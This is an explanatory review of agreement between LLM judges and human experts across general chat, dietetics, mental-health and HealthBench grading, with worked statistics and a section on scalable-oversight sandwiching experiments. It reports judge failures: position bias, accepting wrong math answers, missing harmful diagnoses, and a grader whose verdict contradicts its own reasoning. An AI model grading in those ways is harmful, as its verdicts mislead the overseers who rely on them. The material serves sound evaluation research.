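# Agreement between frontier-model judges and human domain experts

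## What it means for a model judge to agree with experts

A model judge is a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude) used to score or compare outputs, usually those of other language models. A domain expert is a person with professional training in the field of the task, such as a physician for a hospital summary or an attorney for a legal memo. Judge-expert agreement is how often, or how closely, their verdicts match on the same items. The measured agreement depends on how many verdicts are possible, how unevenly the items are spread across those verdicts, how often experts contradict one another, and whose verdict the researchers treat as correct. Chen, Wen and Zulkernine (2025), in *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text*, report two valid agreement figures, 83 percent and 51 percent, for one judge on one set of medical summaries.

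### How a model judge works

The researcher writes a prompt that contains the original question or document, the output to assess, and instructions on what to look for. Some researchers add a correct answer, or retrieved material such as a clinical guideline. The judge replies with a verdict, often after written reasoning. In the 134 studies reviewed in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), judges scored one output against a rubric (a written list of criteria), picked the better of two, checked an output's facts against a reference text, or attached a label such as safe or unsafe.

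Chen and colleagues used pairwise comparison. Their judge, GPT-4 Turbo, was given two summaries of the same medical text, without the names of the models that wrote them, and answered A, B or tie. Judges tend to favor whichever output comes first, or sometimes second, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders and declared a winner only if the same summary won both times. Reversing the order changed the verdict on 12 to 36 percent of pairs, depending on the dataset. In *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues at Bloomberg instead had several models rate legal search results and answers on a scale from 1 to 4.

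People want model judges because expert hours are scarce and costly. Chen and colleagues could recruit only four medical experts, all unpaid volunteers, who graded 246 pairs of summaries. A model can grade that many in minutes. Older automatic measures are also inexpensive, but they count the words an output shares with a reference text, and a summary that gives the wrong dose may share nearly all of them. In healthcare, Li and colleagues counted 7 studies using model judges in 2024, 81 in 2025, and 46 in the first two months of 2026. The most common judge in these studies was GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so a good deal of the published evidence on agreement comes from judges weaker than the ones now in use.

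### Sandwiching and the expert tier

Model judges also turn up in research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising an AI system that may know more about the task than its supervisor does. Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment for this in 2021 under the name sandwiching, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, worked it out and ran a first version. (*Confirmation bias* (2025) traces an earlier form of the idea to Irving and Askell in 2019.)

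In a sandwiching experiment, researchers choose a task at which the model is more capable than ordinary people and less capable than specialists. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model. They may question it, compare its answers or train it further, but they may not use any help from experts, including anything experts have already written. Once the non-experts are satisfied, experts check the result. Cotra's example was whether people with no clinical training could get a language model to give only sound medical advice, with clinicians checking the outcome only at the end. Bowman and colleagues treat the experts' evaluation as an upper bound on the quality of supervision. The expert tier consists of whoever supplies the reference verdicts, which the researchers treat as correct when they score everyone else.

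In the first experiment, Bowman and colleagues scored answers against an existing key instead of using experts. The questions were multiple-choice, some from professional and academic exams and others about long stories that participants had five minutes to work with. People who could talk to an unreliable assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points. The researchers describe the absence of experts as a relaxation of the design and acknowledge that it limits how precisely they can measure success. It also limits the choice of tasks to those with an answer key. For a treatment plan or a research proposal, each new output needs its own judgment, which a model judge can supply when no expert is available.

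Models can also take over the other human role. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a small model and trained a much stronger model on its labels, though they kept ground-truth labels for scoring. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, used models in both roles. They wrote descriptions of what 37 websites should do, based on real sites. Working from one of these descriptions, DeepSeek-R1 played a non-expert user. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro questioned this simulated user and drafted a specification. Qwen3-235B then took the expert's role and checked the specification against a list of individual requirements taken from the original description. The score was the share of requirements that the specification satisfied.

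Qwen3-235B could serve as the judge, though it was hardly stronger than GPT-5, because the list already held most of the expertise. It only had to decide whether a document mentioned, for example, user authentication. This differs from the usual picture of the practice, in which a stronger model stands in for the expert. A judge that has to decide whether a diagnosis is right has no such help, and its errors directly affect the measured result of the oversight method. Anyone considering a model for that role first needs to know how well its verdicts match those of the experts it would replace.

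### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It can be high for an uninteresting reason: if both raters accept nearly everything, they will agree nearly always, whether or not either has read the outputs. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two raters assigned verdicts at random, each giving each verdict as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it equals chance, and negative when it is worse than chance.

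Suppose a physician and a model judge each call 90 percent of a set of answers acceptable, and they agree on 88 percent of the set. If their verdicts were independent, both would accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the answers and both would reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent, so pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. For 100 answers, this means that both accept 84, both reject 4, only the physician rejects 6, and only the judge rejects 6. The judge therefore caught 4 of the 10 answers that the physician found unacceptable. If the purpose is to catch bad medical advice, the kappa of 0.33 describes this judge much better than the 88 percent agreement does. A program that accepted every answer unread would agree with the physician 90 percent of the time, more often than the judge does, but its kappa would be 0.

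On Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, which *LAMUS* (2026) reprints for its collection of legal arguments, 0.33 is "fair". Values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". These labels are conventions, and not everyone accepts them. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) cites 0.60 as a usual minimum for strong agreement and adds that many texts set it at 0.80. The same paper reports a real case of the problem illustrated by the physician example. Three model judges with identical prompts agreed on a high percentage of items in one category simply because the data were so unbalanced, but their kappa, averaged over all comparisons, was only 0.118.

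Percent agreement is also hard to compare between tasks with different numbers of options. In the Bloomberg study, GPT-4o gave the same rating as the human raters on 56 percent of items, far below the earlier 88 percent, but its kappa of 0.35 was slightly above that of the judge in the physician example. This is because chance produces far fewer matches on a four-point scale (about 32 percent here, solving the formula for pₑ). A figure such as 80 percent agreement means little without the number of options and how often the raters used each.

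Raw agreement can exceed kappa even when the ratings are evenly split between categories. Li and colleagues cite a study with 80 percent raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59, and they attribute the difference to one category dominating the ratings. Those figures imply a chance agreement, pₑ, of about 0.51. Two raters who split their verdicts evenly on a yes-or-no question would have a pₑ of 0.50, so 0.51 would suggest an imbalance only if the raters had more than two labels to choose from.

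Pradhan and colleagues argue that kappa can also understate agreement, because the standard corrections overestimate chance agreement when ratings pile up at one end of the scale. They prefer a newer statistic, Gwet's AC2, which is less sensitive to this skew. By that measure, GPT-4o's agreement with the human raters rises from 0.35 to 0.78. However, most of the rise probably comes from how the statistics treat near misses. Plain kappa counts a 3 against a 4 as total disagreement, the same as a 1 against a 4, whereas the version of AC2 that gave 0.78 grants most of the credit for a near miss. Krippendorff's alpha, which also gives credit for near misses but which the Bloomberg team distrusts on skewed data, was already 0.70.

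Correlation measures whether the judge's scores rise and fall with the experts' scores. A judge that scores every answer exactly one point lower than the experts do correlates perfectly with them but never agrees with them. In the Bloomberg data, Llama 2 70B gave the same rating as the humans on only 26 percent of items (κ = 0.07), yet its rank correlation with them was 0.68, higher than the 0.64 of Claude 3 Opus, which matched them on 40 percent. For this reason, *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses correlation only as a first step and then computes kappa. A good correlation may be enough for ranking search results, but it is not enough for a rule that releases every summary with a score of 3 or more.

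### The ceiling that expert error sets

When an expert makes a mistake, a judge that answers correctly disagrees with the expert. Suppose each item has one right option and one wrong option, and each expert picks the right one with probability q, independently of the others. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the probability that they agree is q² + (1 − q)². A judge that is right with probability s agrees with a single expert with probability qs + (1 − q)(1 − s).

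If q is 0.9, two experts agree 0.81 + 0.01 = 82 percent of the time. A perfect judge, with s = 1, agrees with one expert 90 percent of the time, and under these assumptions no judge can do better, because the expert is wrong on the other 10 percent. A judge can therefore agree with an expert more often than the experts agree with one another just by making fewer errors than they do. This could explain a study that finds 90 percent agreement between judge and physician but 82 percent between physicians.

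Subtracting the formula for agreement between experts from the one for agreement between judge and expert gives (2q − 1)(s − q). As long as experts do better than a coin toss, this is positive exactly when s is larger than q. So on these assumptions, a judge agrees with experts more than they agree with each other exactly when it is more accurate than a single expert. The factor 2q − 1 also shrinks the differences between judges. When q is 0.9, a 10-point gap in accuracy between two judges becomes an 8-point gap in agreement with experts. When q is 0.75, it becomes a 5-point gap, experts agree with each other 62.5 percent of the time, and a perfect judge agrees with them 75 percent of the time. Good and mediocre judges therefore have similar agreement rates on material where experts are less accurate, and telling them apart takes many more items.

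The formulas can also be used in reverse, to estimate accuracy from published agreement rates. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behavior in AI systems, six recruited annotators and a model judge labeled whether each response was a violation. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88.9 percent of items (κ = 0.76), and the judge agreed with annotators on 86.7 percent (κ = 0.71). If errors were independent, the annotators would be right about 94 percent of the time and the judge about 92 percent. But there were only 90 comparisons between humans, and in a sample of that size the gap in agreement amounts to two verdicts, too few to show that the judge is the worse rater.

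The assumption of independent errors is doubtful. Some items are hard for everyone. Physicians who learned from the same guidelines will share some blind spots, and a model that learned from those guidelines may have them too. If q stays at 0.9 but two experts are wrong together on 5 percent of items, instead of the 1 percent that independence implies, they agree with each other 90 percent of the time. A perfect judge would also agree with each of them 90 percent of the time. If the joint errors go above 5 percent, the perfect judge agrees with each expert less than they agree with each other, and looks like the outlier. A judge that repeats the experts' mistakes can agree with them more than 90 percent of the time.

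Designers of statistical tests for judges recognize this problem. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which offers a way to decide whether a model can replace a human annotator, includes simulations in which several annotators have the same bias. A judge may also make the same errors as the model it is grading, and Li and colleagues warn of this especially when both come from the same model family. Researchers cannot tell from agreement figures alone which of these situations applies. They also need at least some items whose right answer they know by other means. The derivation does not apply to questions of taste, which have no right answer.

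### Agreement on single outputs and on whole systems

A model judge can agree with experts about single outputs (item-level agreement) or about the average scores or ranking of whole models (system-level agreement). A judge with poor item-level agreement can still have good system-level agreement, because averaging cancels errors in opposite directions.

In the medical summaries, for example, GPT-4 gave the same verdict as the majority of the experts on only about 51 percent of pairs. Yet when Chen and colleagues set ties aside and averaged over their five datasets, GPT-4 preferred Llama 2 to GPT-3.5 in 65.9 percent of pairs and the experts did so in 68.3 percent. The gap was wider on some individual datasets. On one collection of patients' questions, GPT-4 preferred Llama 2 in 60 percent of pairs, while the experts preferred it in 44 percent and so ranked it below GPT-3.5. On a collection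 of answers from several sources, GPT-4 preferred Llama 2 in 62 percent of pairs and the experts in 89 percent. These differences happened to offset each other in the average. Also, with only two systems to rank, a judge guessing at random would get the order right half the time.

A judge can also agree with experts on most items and still rank the systems wrongly. Suppose experts prefer system A in 55 of 100 comparisons, and a judge agrees with them on 90 of the 100. If its 10 disagreements all favor system B, A wins only 45 and the ranking flips. The system-level result depends on whether the judge's errors lean to one side. A sandwiching experiment compares average quality under different methods of supervision, so scattered errors in the expert tier do less damage than a mild but steady preference for the style of output that one method produces. A hospital that uses a judge to hold back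 individual summaries, however, needs item-level agreement.

Averaging over criteria can mislead in the same way as averaging over datasets. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.74 between a human consensus and the majority vote of three model judges on replies to users who show signs of psychosis. Kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.34, for whether the reply embellishes, to 0.97, for whether it fails to refer the user to help.

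### Which expert counts as the reference

The same GPT-4 verdicts matched at least one of the four experts on 83 percent of pairs, but a majority of the experts on 51 percent. Agreement with individual experts ranged from 37 to 51 percent. The experts often disagreed with each other, and all four gave the same verdict on only 19 percent of pairs. The average kappa between two experts was between 0.04 and 0.24, depending on the dataset.

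Disagreement like this makes it very easy to match "at least one expert". On the 81 percent of pairs where the experts were not unanimous, at least two of the three possible verdicts had been chosen by an expert. A judge that picked verdicts at random would have matched some expert on at least 60 percent of all pairs. Most of GPT-4's failures to match any expert were ties, though, and it chose a summary that none of the four experts had chosen in only 7 of 246 cases.

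The table uses the model from the previous derivation to show how much the choice of reference alone can change the agreement rate. It assumes two options and three experts who are each right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, and gives the percentage of items on which a judge would match each reference.

| Reference | Perfect judge | Judge as accurate as one expert | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
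| One expert | 90.0 | 82.0 | 50.0 |
| Majority of three | 97.2 | 87.8 | 50.0 |
| At least one of three | 99.9 | 92.6 | 63.5 |

A judge exactly as good as one expert could therefore be reported as agreeing with experts 82, 88 or 93 percent of the time. The majority is a sensible reference for estimating accuracy, since three experts voting are right more often than one alone. But if a study compares the judge's agreement with the majority to the agreement between pairs of experts, the comparison favors the judge, because the majority is less noisy than a single expert. Comparing each expert with a majority that includes that expert's own vote doesn't fix this, because it favors the experts instead. In this example, an expert on the panel would match its majority 91 percent of the time, compared with 87.8 percent for an equally good outsider.

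*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, a 2026 benchmark, compares a judge's labels with the combined verdicts of five experts and with each expert's own verdicts. Against the combined verdicts, the judge's kappa was 0.77 to 0.84 on three dimensions of quality, within the range for pairs of experts on each dimension. That comparison somewhat favors the judge, so the comparison with individual experts is more useful. The judge's kappa with each expert was between 0.66 and 0.88, while kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.91.

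The cleanest approach is to substitute the judge for an expert. *DeepSurvey* (2026), which presents a system that writes surveys of scientific literature, replaces one expert at a time on its panel with the model judge, then with another human to see how much agreement to expect. It also compares the judge and experts in pairs. Kappa averaged 0.65 between the judge and an expert and 0.70 between two experts, so on that panel the judge agreed with the experts slightly less than they agreed with each other.

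## General chat compared with dietetics and mental health

### Where the 80 percent figure comes from

The claim that a model judge agrees with experts more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as experts agree with each other, comes from a study of general chat. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and had six models answer them. The models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training. The question set, MT-Bench, covers writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, math, coding, the sciences and the humanities. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with A. Few of the questions require professional expertise.

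The experts were 58 people, mostly graduate students from more than ten universities. The researchers called them experts because they considered them more skilled than average crowd workers. Each judged answers to at least 20 questions, for about $35 an hour, and together they cast around 3,000 votes. The researchers assigned the questions at random, so an engineering student could be judging an answer about monetary policy.

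GPT-4 judged the same pairs of answers in both orders, and the researchers counted a verdict that changed with the order as a tie. The table gives the percentage of comparisons on which two raters agreed.

| Raters | Ties left out | Ties included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a human, opening question | 85 | 66 |
| Two humans, opening question | 81 | 63 |
| GPT-4 and a human, follow-up | 85 | 66 |
| Two humans, follow-up | 82 | 67 |
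| Random guessing | 50 | 33 |

The famous figure excludes ties. This removed 36 percent of the comparisons between GPT-4 and a human on the opening questions, probably the closest calls. Among the remaining comparisons, agreement rose from about 70 percent when the two models being judged had similar win rates to nearly 100 percent for the most lopsided pairs. The benchmark includes many lopsided pairs, such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B.

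GPT-4's four-point lead over the humans disappears when both are compared with the labelers' majority vote, as Zheng and colleagues do in an appendix. With ties excluded, GPT-4 matches the majority 85 percent of the time on the opening questions, and an individual labeler matches it 90 percent of the time, though the labelers' own votes seem to count toward that majority. Together, the two comparisons suggest that GPT-4 predicted which answer the graduate students would prefer about as well as another graduate student would.

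GPT-4 did about as well with the general public. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors ask two anonymous models their own question and vote for the better answer. In a sample of 3,000 of these votes, GPT-4 agreed with the visitors 87 percent of the time with ties excluded and 64 percent with ties included. The questions and some of the models were different, but these results don't suggest that the labelers' expertise made them harder to match.

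When labelers disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its reasoning. The labelers considered it reasonable in 75 percent of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34 percent. Zheng and colleagues think GPT-4 can therefore help people judge better. The results could also mean that labelers without a strong view were persuaded by a fluent argument, and it is hard to tell which explanation is correct when a question has no right answer.

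GPT-4 predicted people's preferences well but could not be trusted to check facts, and it did badly on math questions that had right answers. The researchers gave it answers to ten math problems in both orders, and in 14 of the 20 trials it accepted a wrong answer as correct. It could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, but the wrong answers misled it. When the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem first and then gave it that solution as a reference, the failures fell from 14 to 3.

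The results above are for a judge from 2023. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested six later models against the MT-Bench votes, using 120 comparisons judged by three of the experts. The test leaves out one expert at a time and compares how well the model and that expert match the others. A model passes if, for at least half of the experts, it does better than the expert or falls short by less than a set margin. None of the six passed. GPT-4o, the best, matched the majority on 68 percent of comparisons with ties included, which is close to GPT-4's earlier result, while two experts agreed on 66 percent. With so few comparisons, a model can fail this test without being worse than the people it would replace.

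Newer models have not made this kind of preference much easier to predict, because people agree so little about it. *AltRA-Test* includes MultiPref, a collection of human preferences between model outputs. The annotators' chance-corrected agreement on it was only 0.28. Replacing one annotator in a panel of three with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the panel's agreement to 0.33, while replacing one with GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.24.

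### Dietitians and clinical psychologists

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, ran a similar comparison in which experts judged answers in their own field. They recruited ten registered dietitians, who averaged 9.6 years of experience, and ten clinical psychologists, who averaged 15.2. They wrote 25 questions for each field, based on what people ask chatbots, on subjects such as food allergies, disease-specific diets, anxiety and bipolar disorder. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo answered every question. The experts and the judge model, GPT-4, then picked the better answer to each question and explained why.

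GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64 percent of the time, while the dietitians agreed with each other 75 percent of the time. For the psychologists, the figures were 60 and 72 percent. Adding an expert persona, a line in the prompt telling GPT-4 that it was a dietitian or a clinical psychologist, raised its agreement to 68 percent with the dietitians and 64 percent with the psychologists. The paper's abstract reports these higher figures, so citations are likely to use them.

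The sample is small. Every overall figure for the judge is a multiple of 4 percent, as would happen if the researchers had combined the experts' votes into one verdict for each of the 25 questions. If they did, the persona raised agreement by only one question in each field, which is very weak evidence that personas work. The judge would also have had the easier target, so the real gap between GPT-4 and an individual dietitian or psychologist could be wider than it looks.

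Some of the drop from 85 percent on MT-Bench to 60 and 64 percent comes from the treatment of ties. Szymanski and colleagues made everyone choose, however close the two answers were. If GPT-4 and the MT-Bench labelers had also been forced to choose, and had agreed half the time on the comparisons that the 85 percent leaves out, their agreement on the opening questions would have been 0.64 × 85 + 0.36 × 50, or about 72 percent. The same calculation lowers agreement between two labelers from 81 to about 71 percent.

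That is very close to the 72 percent for psychologists and not far from the 75 percent for dietitians, so the professionals were apparently no more divided than the graduate students. But the judge, which was level with the graduate students, was 11 or 12 points below the professionals, or 7 or 8 with the persona. Twelve points is three questions out of 25, so I trust the direction of this result, which is the same in both fields, more than its size.

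Each question also came with two narrower ones, each about accuracy, clarity, professional standards, educational value or personalization. On accuracy, GPT-4 without the persona agreed with the psychologists 80 percent of the time and with the dietitians 56 percent. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that training data contain more fads and conflicting advice about diet than about mental health. On clarity, the persona lowered agreement with the psychologists from 70 to 40 percent, but each category had only about ten questions per field, so that drop amounts to three questions.

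The researchers then put the overall question to ten lay users for each field, recruited through Prolific. GPT-4 agreed with them 80 percent of the time in both fields, well above its agreement with the experts, and the persona lowered this to 76 percent. Szymanski and colleagues had expected a result like this because developers train chat models largely on lay people's preferences, but they did not test that explanation directly. They report a highly significant difference between lay users and experts, but a p-value that low requires counting each person's vote separately, even though all the votes concern the same 25 questions. Without the persona, the gap is four questions in dietetics and five in mental health, which chance could produce in either field alone.

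The written explanations are more informative than the percentages. The experts looked first for errors and possible harm. A dietitian rejected an answer for a misleading statement about carbohydrates. A psychologist called another answer "harmful, bad" because it told the user what condition they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems and instead repeated details from the answers.

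GPT-4 also tended to equate clarity with detail, while for the experts a clear answer was one a client could take in. One psychologist preferred a short answer partly because the reader might have obsessive-compulsive disorder, and more information could cause needless worry. Both GPT-4 and the experts, however, liked answers that sent the user to a professional. The researchers asked GPT-4 for its reasons only after it had chosen, so its explanations may be plausible justifications rather than accounts of how it reached its verdicts.

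### Suicide-risk conversations scored with a rubric

A later study of mental health had a very different result. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checked the model judge used in VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) against clinicians. VERA-MH tests how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. Spring Health developed the test and employed most of the researchers and all of the clinicians.

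The researchers recorded 90 conversations in which language models played users with different levels of suicide risk and talked to one of three chatbots: GPT-4o, GPT-5.0 or Gemini 3 Pro. Three of six licensed clinicians rated each conversation on whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it directly, guided the user to human care, kept the conversation supportive and respected the limits of what an AI should do. They rated each of these five dimensions as "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" or "not relevant".

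Rating with the rubric depends much less on taste than choosing the better answer does. The form has 30 defined items, and the worst fault found on a dimension determines the rating for that dimension. For example, a chatbot that fails to give crisis resources when they are needed is rated "high potential for harm" on guidance to human care, however kind its tone. The judge's prompt contained the same items and instructions as the clinicians' form.

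Bentley and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. Alpha was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between GPT-4o, the main judge, and the clinicians' consensus. The comparison with the consensus slightly favors the judge. When the researchers treated GPT-4o as one more rater alongside the clinicians, alpha was 0.76. Pairs of clinicians disagreed on 229 of 1,350 ratings, and GPT-4o disagreed with individual clinicians on 232 of 1,350, so raw agreement was 83 percent in both cases.

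The other three judges, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached an alpha of 0.77 to 0.82 against the consensus. Sonnet 4.5 had the highest alpha but caught the fewest serious problems, matching 82 of the 106 ratings that the consensus put at "high potential for harm". GPT-5.2 matched 90 despite a lower alpha of 0.78. The margins of error overlap, but missed cases are a better guide than alpha for choosing a judge to screen for dangerous chatbots.

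GPT-4o also rarely flagged the chatbot for diagnosing the user, which resembles the psychologist's complaint about vague symptoms. In 27 of their 270 ratings of how well the chatbot respected the limits of AI, clinicians gave it a "high potential for harm" rating because it had diagnosed the user. GPT-4o did so in 1 of its 90 ratings. Counting all reasons, GPT-4o gave this rating in 3 percent of conversations, compared with 14 percent of the clinicians' ratings. The rubric given to GPT-4o lists diagnosing the user as harmful, so it apparently applied that criterion differently from the clinicians.

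Agreement also varied with the chatbot under review. Alpha between GPT-4o and the consensus was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 for those with Gemini 3. The simpler explanation is that some chatbots write longer, more complex replies, which the researchers had found harder to rate consistently during practice. The judge might also share errors with its own model, but the clinicians too agreed with each other most on the GPT-4o conversations, and the other judges' results on those conversations were not clearly different. With 30 conversations per chatbot, there is too little data to tell which explanation is right.

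### What differs between the two mental-health studies

The two studies used different measures, so the table gives the preference study's 60 percent agreement as a kappa of 0.20, assuming that chance agreement was 50 percent.

| | Szymanski and colleagues, psychologists | Bentley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 25 questions, two answers each | 90 simulated conversations |
| Task | Pick the better answer | Rate five dimensions with a rubric |
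| Main judge | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Judge-expert agreement | 60% (64% with persona) | 83% |
| Expert-expert agreement | 72% | 83% |
| Judge-expert, chance-corrected | about 0.20 (0.28 with persona) | 0.76 |
| Expert-expert, chance-corrected | about 0.44 | 0.77 |

The clinicians in the second study agreed much better with each other, as well as with the judge. A stronger judge cannot explain the higher agreement among clinicians. The rubric is the obvious candidate. *VERA-MH* (2026) says that narrowing the rubric's questions and arranging them in a fixed flow helped bring judge-clinician agreement to at least 0.77, but it does not report a controlled comparison with a looser rubric.

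The clinicians also had training that the psychologists in the preference study did not. They practiced with the rubric before they started and received feedback after each set of 30 conversations. They also all came from one company with its own ways of handling risk. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated agreement and that outside clinicians might do worse. The subject matter probably made agreement easier too. Raters can check a transcript to see whether a chatbot asked about suicidal thoughts, while which of two explanations of cognitive behavioral therapy is better depends partly on the reader. Physicians' rubrics for health conversations may likewise settle part of the judgment in advance.

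Narrower questions alone do not seem to be enough to ensure high agreement. Agreement on those in the preference study ranged from 40 to 80 percent. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* includes a larger example, in which four experts answered ten questions about the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer youth. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority answer on 63 percent of the ratings, and two experts agreed with each other on 69 percent. All six models passed the test on the question about sensitivity, but all six failed on four of the other nine.

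Good agreement among people also doesn't guarantee that a model judge will agree with them. On a dataset about loneliness in *AltRA-Test*, the annotators' chance-corrected agreement was 0.90. Replacing one annotator with any of eleven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, lowered it to 0.61 or less.

The judge's effect is harder to isolate. GPT-5.2 did no better overall than GPT-4o on the suicide-risk conversations, but nobody ran the original GPT-4 on them, and nobody has rerun the dietetics and psychology comparisons with GPT-5.2. To separate the rubric's effect from the judge's, the same clinicians would have to assess the same conversations twice, once by simple preference and once with the rubric, alongside both an old judge and a new one.

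## Health conversations graded against physicians' criteria

HealthBench, a test that Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, has a separate list of criteria for each conversation, whereas the clinicians in the suicide-risk study rated every conversation with the same rubric. Each of its 5,000 conversations about health, most of them generated by a language model, ends with a message from a patient or a health worker that the model under test has to answer. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote the criteria. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a similar test in Chinese, reports that HealthBench has 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. OpenAI followed HealthBench in 2026 with HealthBench Professional, which is based on clinicians'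 real chats.

The physicians decide in advance what a good reply should contain. A model judge, called the grader, then checks only whether a particular reply contains it.

### How the grader decides on one criterion

*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a clinician asks for help with a hemophilia patient. The patient has a large joint bleed that clotting factor hasn't stopped, and their blood pressure is still dropping. One criterion gives 10 points if the reply tells the clinician in its first one or two sentences to call for help, for example from a rapid response team.

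The grader receives the conversation, the reply and this one criterion. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) reprints part of the standard prompt, which requires a short explanation and a verdict of true or false. If a criterion has several parts, the reply must satisfy all of them, but it need not include every example that follows "such as" or "including". Here the reply recommended fluids and more clotting factor but never told the clinician to call anyone, so the verdict is false and the reply gets none of the 10 points.

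Other criteria describe faults and carry negative points. One of them takes away 10 points for failing to direct the user to emergency help. The reply has this fault, so the criterion counts as met and the reply loses the points. The reply earns 7 points for mentioning fluids and misses 8 for not stating a dose of clotting factor. Its total is −3 out of a possible 25.

Graders can get confused when meeting a criterion is not the same as giving a good reply. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested a criterion that a reply fails if it asks the user follow-up questions. They gave the judges a reply made up entirely of follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the reply failed, then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna also wrongly marked it as met, with no explanation.

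### Macro-F1

In the data that OpenAI released for checking graders, physicians marked 77 percent of criteria as met, so a program that always answers "met" looks like a good grader. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compared five judges with physicians on 6,853 items from this data, each a reply paired with one criterion. Where the physicians agreed with each other, always answering "met" would match them 85.2 percent of the time, while GPT-5 matched them 71.8 percent.

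HealthBench uses macro-F1 to avoid this problem. It starts with a separate F1 score for each of the two verdicts:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For "met", TP is the number of items that both the grader and the physician mark as met, FP is the number that only the grader marks as met, and FN is the number that only the physician marks as met. The score for "not met" uses the same formula with the verdicts swapped. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores, so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. The program that always answers "met" scores 0.92 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro-F1 is 0.46.

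The percentages in the table are Ren's, for items on which the physicians agreed. The macro-F1 values follow from them by the formula.

| Judge | Overall agreement (%) | Agreement on "met" items (%) | Agreement on "not met" items (%) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "met" | 85.2 | 100 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.7 | 96.3 | 44.6 | 0.74 |
| Nemotron-253B | 87.4 | 92.9 | 55.3 | 0.74 |
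| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6 | 84.0 | 67.9 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.1 | 80.7 | 69.5 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8 | 70.1 | 81.9 | 0.64 |

GPT-5 had the lowest macro-F1 of the five models because it rejected 30 percent of what the physicians accepted. But it caught more failures than any other model, so someone screening for bad medical advice might prefer it. Ren chose gpt-oss-120b, whose overall share of "met" verdicts was closest to the physicians'.

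### GPT-4.1 and the physicians

OpenAI's grader for HealthBench is GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.79, probably by mistakenly omitting the zero. Agreement ranged from 55 to 75 percent, both between GPT-4.1 and physicians and between physicians themselves.

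Across HealthBench's seven conversation themes, macro-F1 between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73. Physicians disagreed most often about context-seeking (whether a reply asks for missing details), at 30.0 percent of items, followed by emergency referrals at 25.8 percent. They disagreed least about hedging (how a reply handles uncertainty), at 19.2 percent. GPT-4.1's overall score is near the top of the physicians' range, but it is an average over all themes, so it isn't directly comparable with single-theme results.

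The physicians' labels cover only the rubric's 34 "consensus" criteria, which several physicians had validated and which recur across many conversations. They don't cover the tens of thousands of criteria that were each written for a single conversation. Those criteria involve more specific medical content, which a grader could be better or worse at recognizing.

### Why physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed the labels behind this check, which are 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 items. Exactly two physicians judged almost every item. Physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of items, and since 77 percent of their verdicts were "met", this gives a kappa of only about 0.36.

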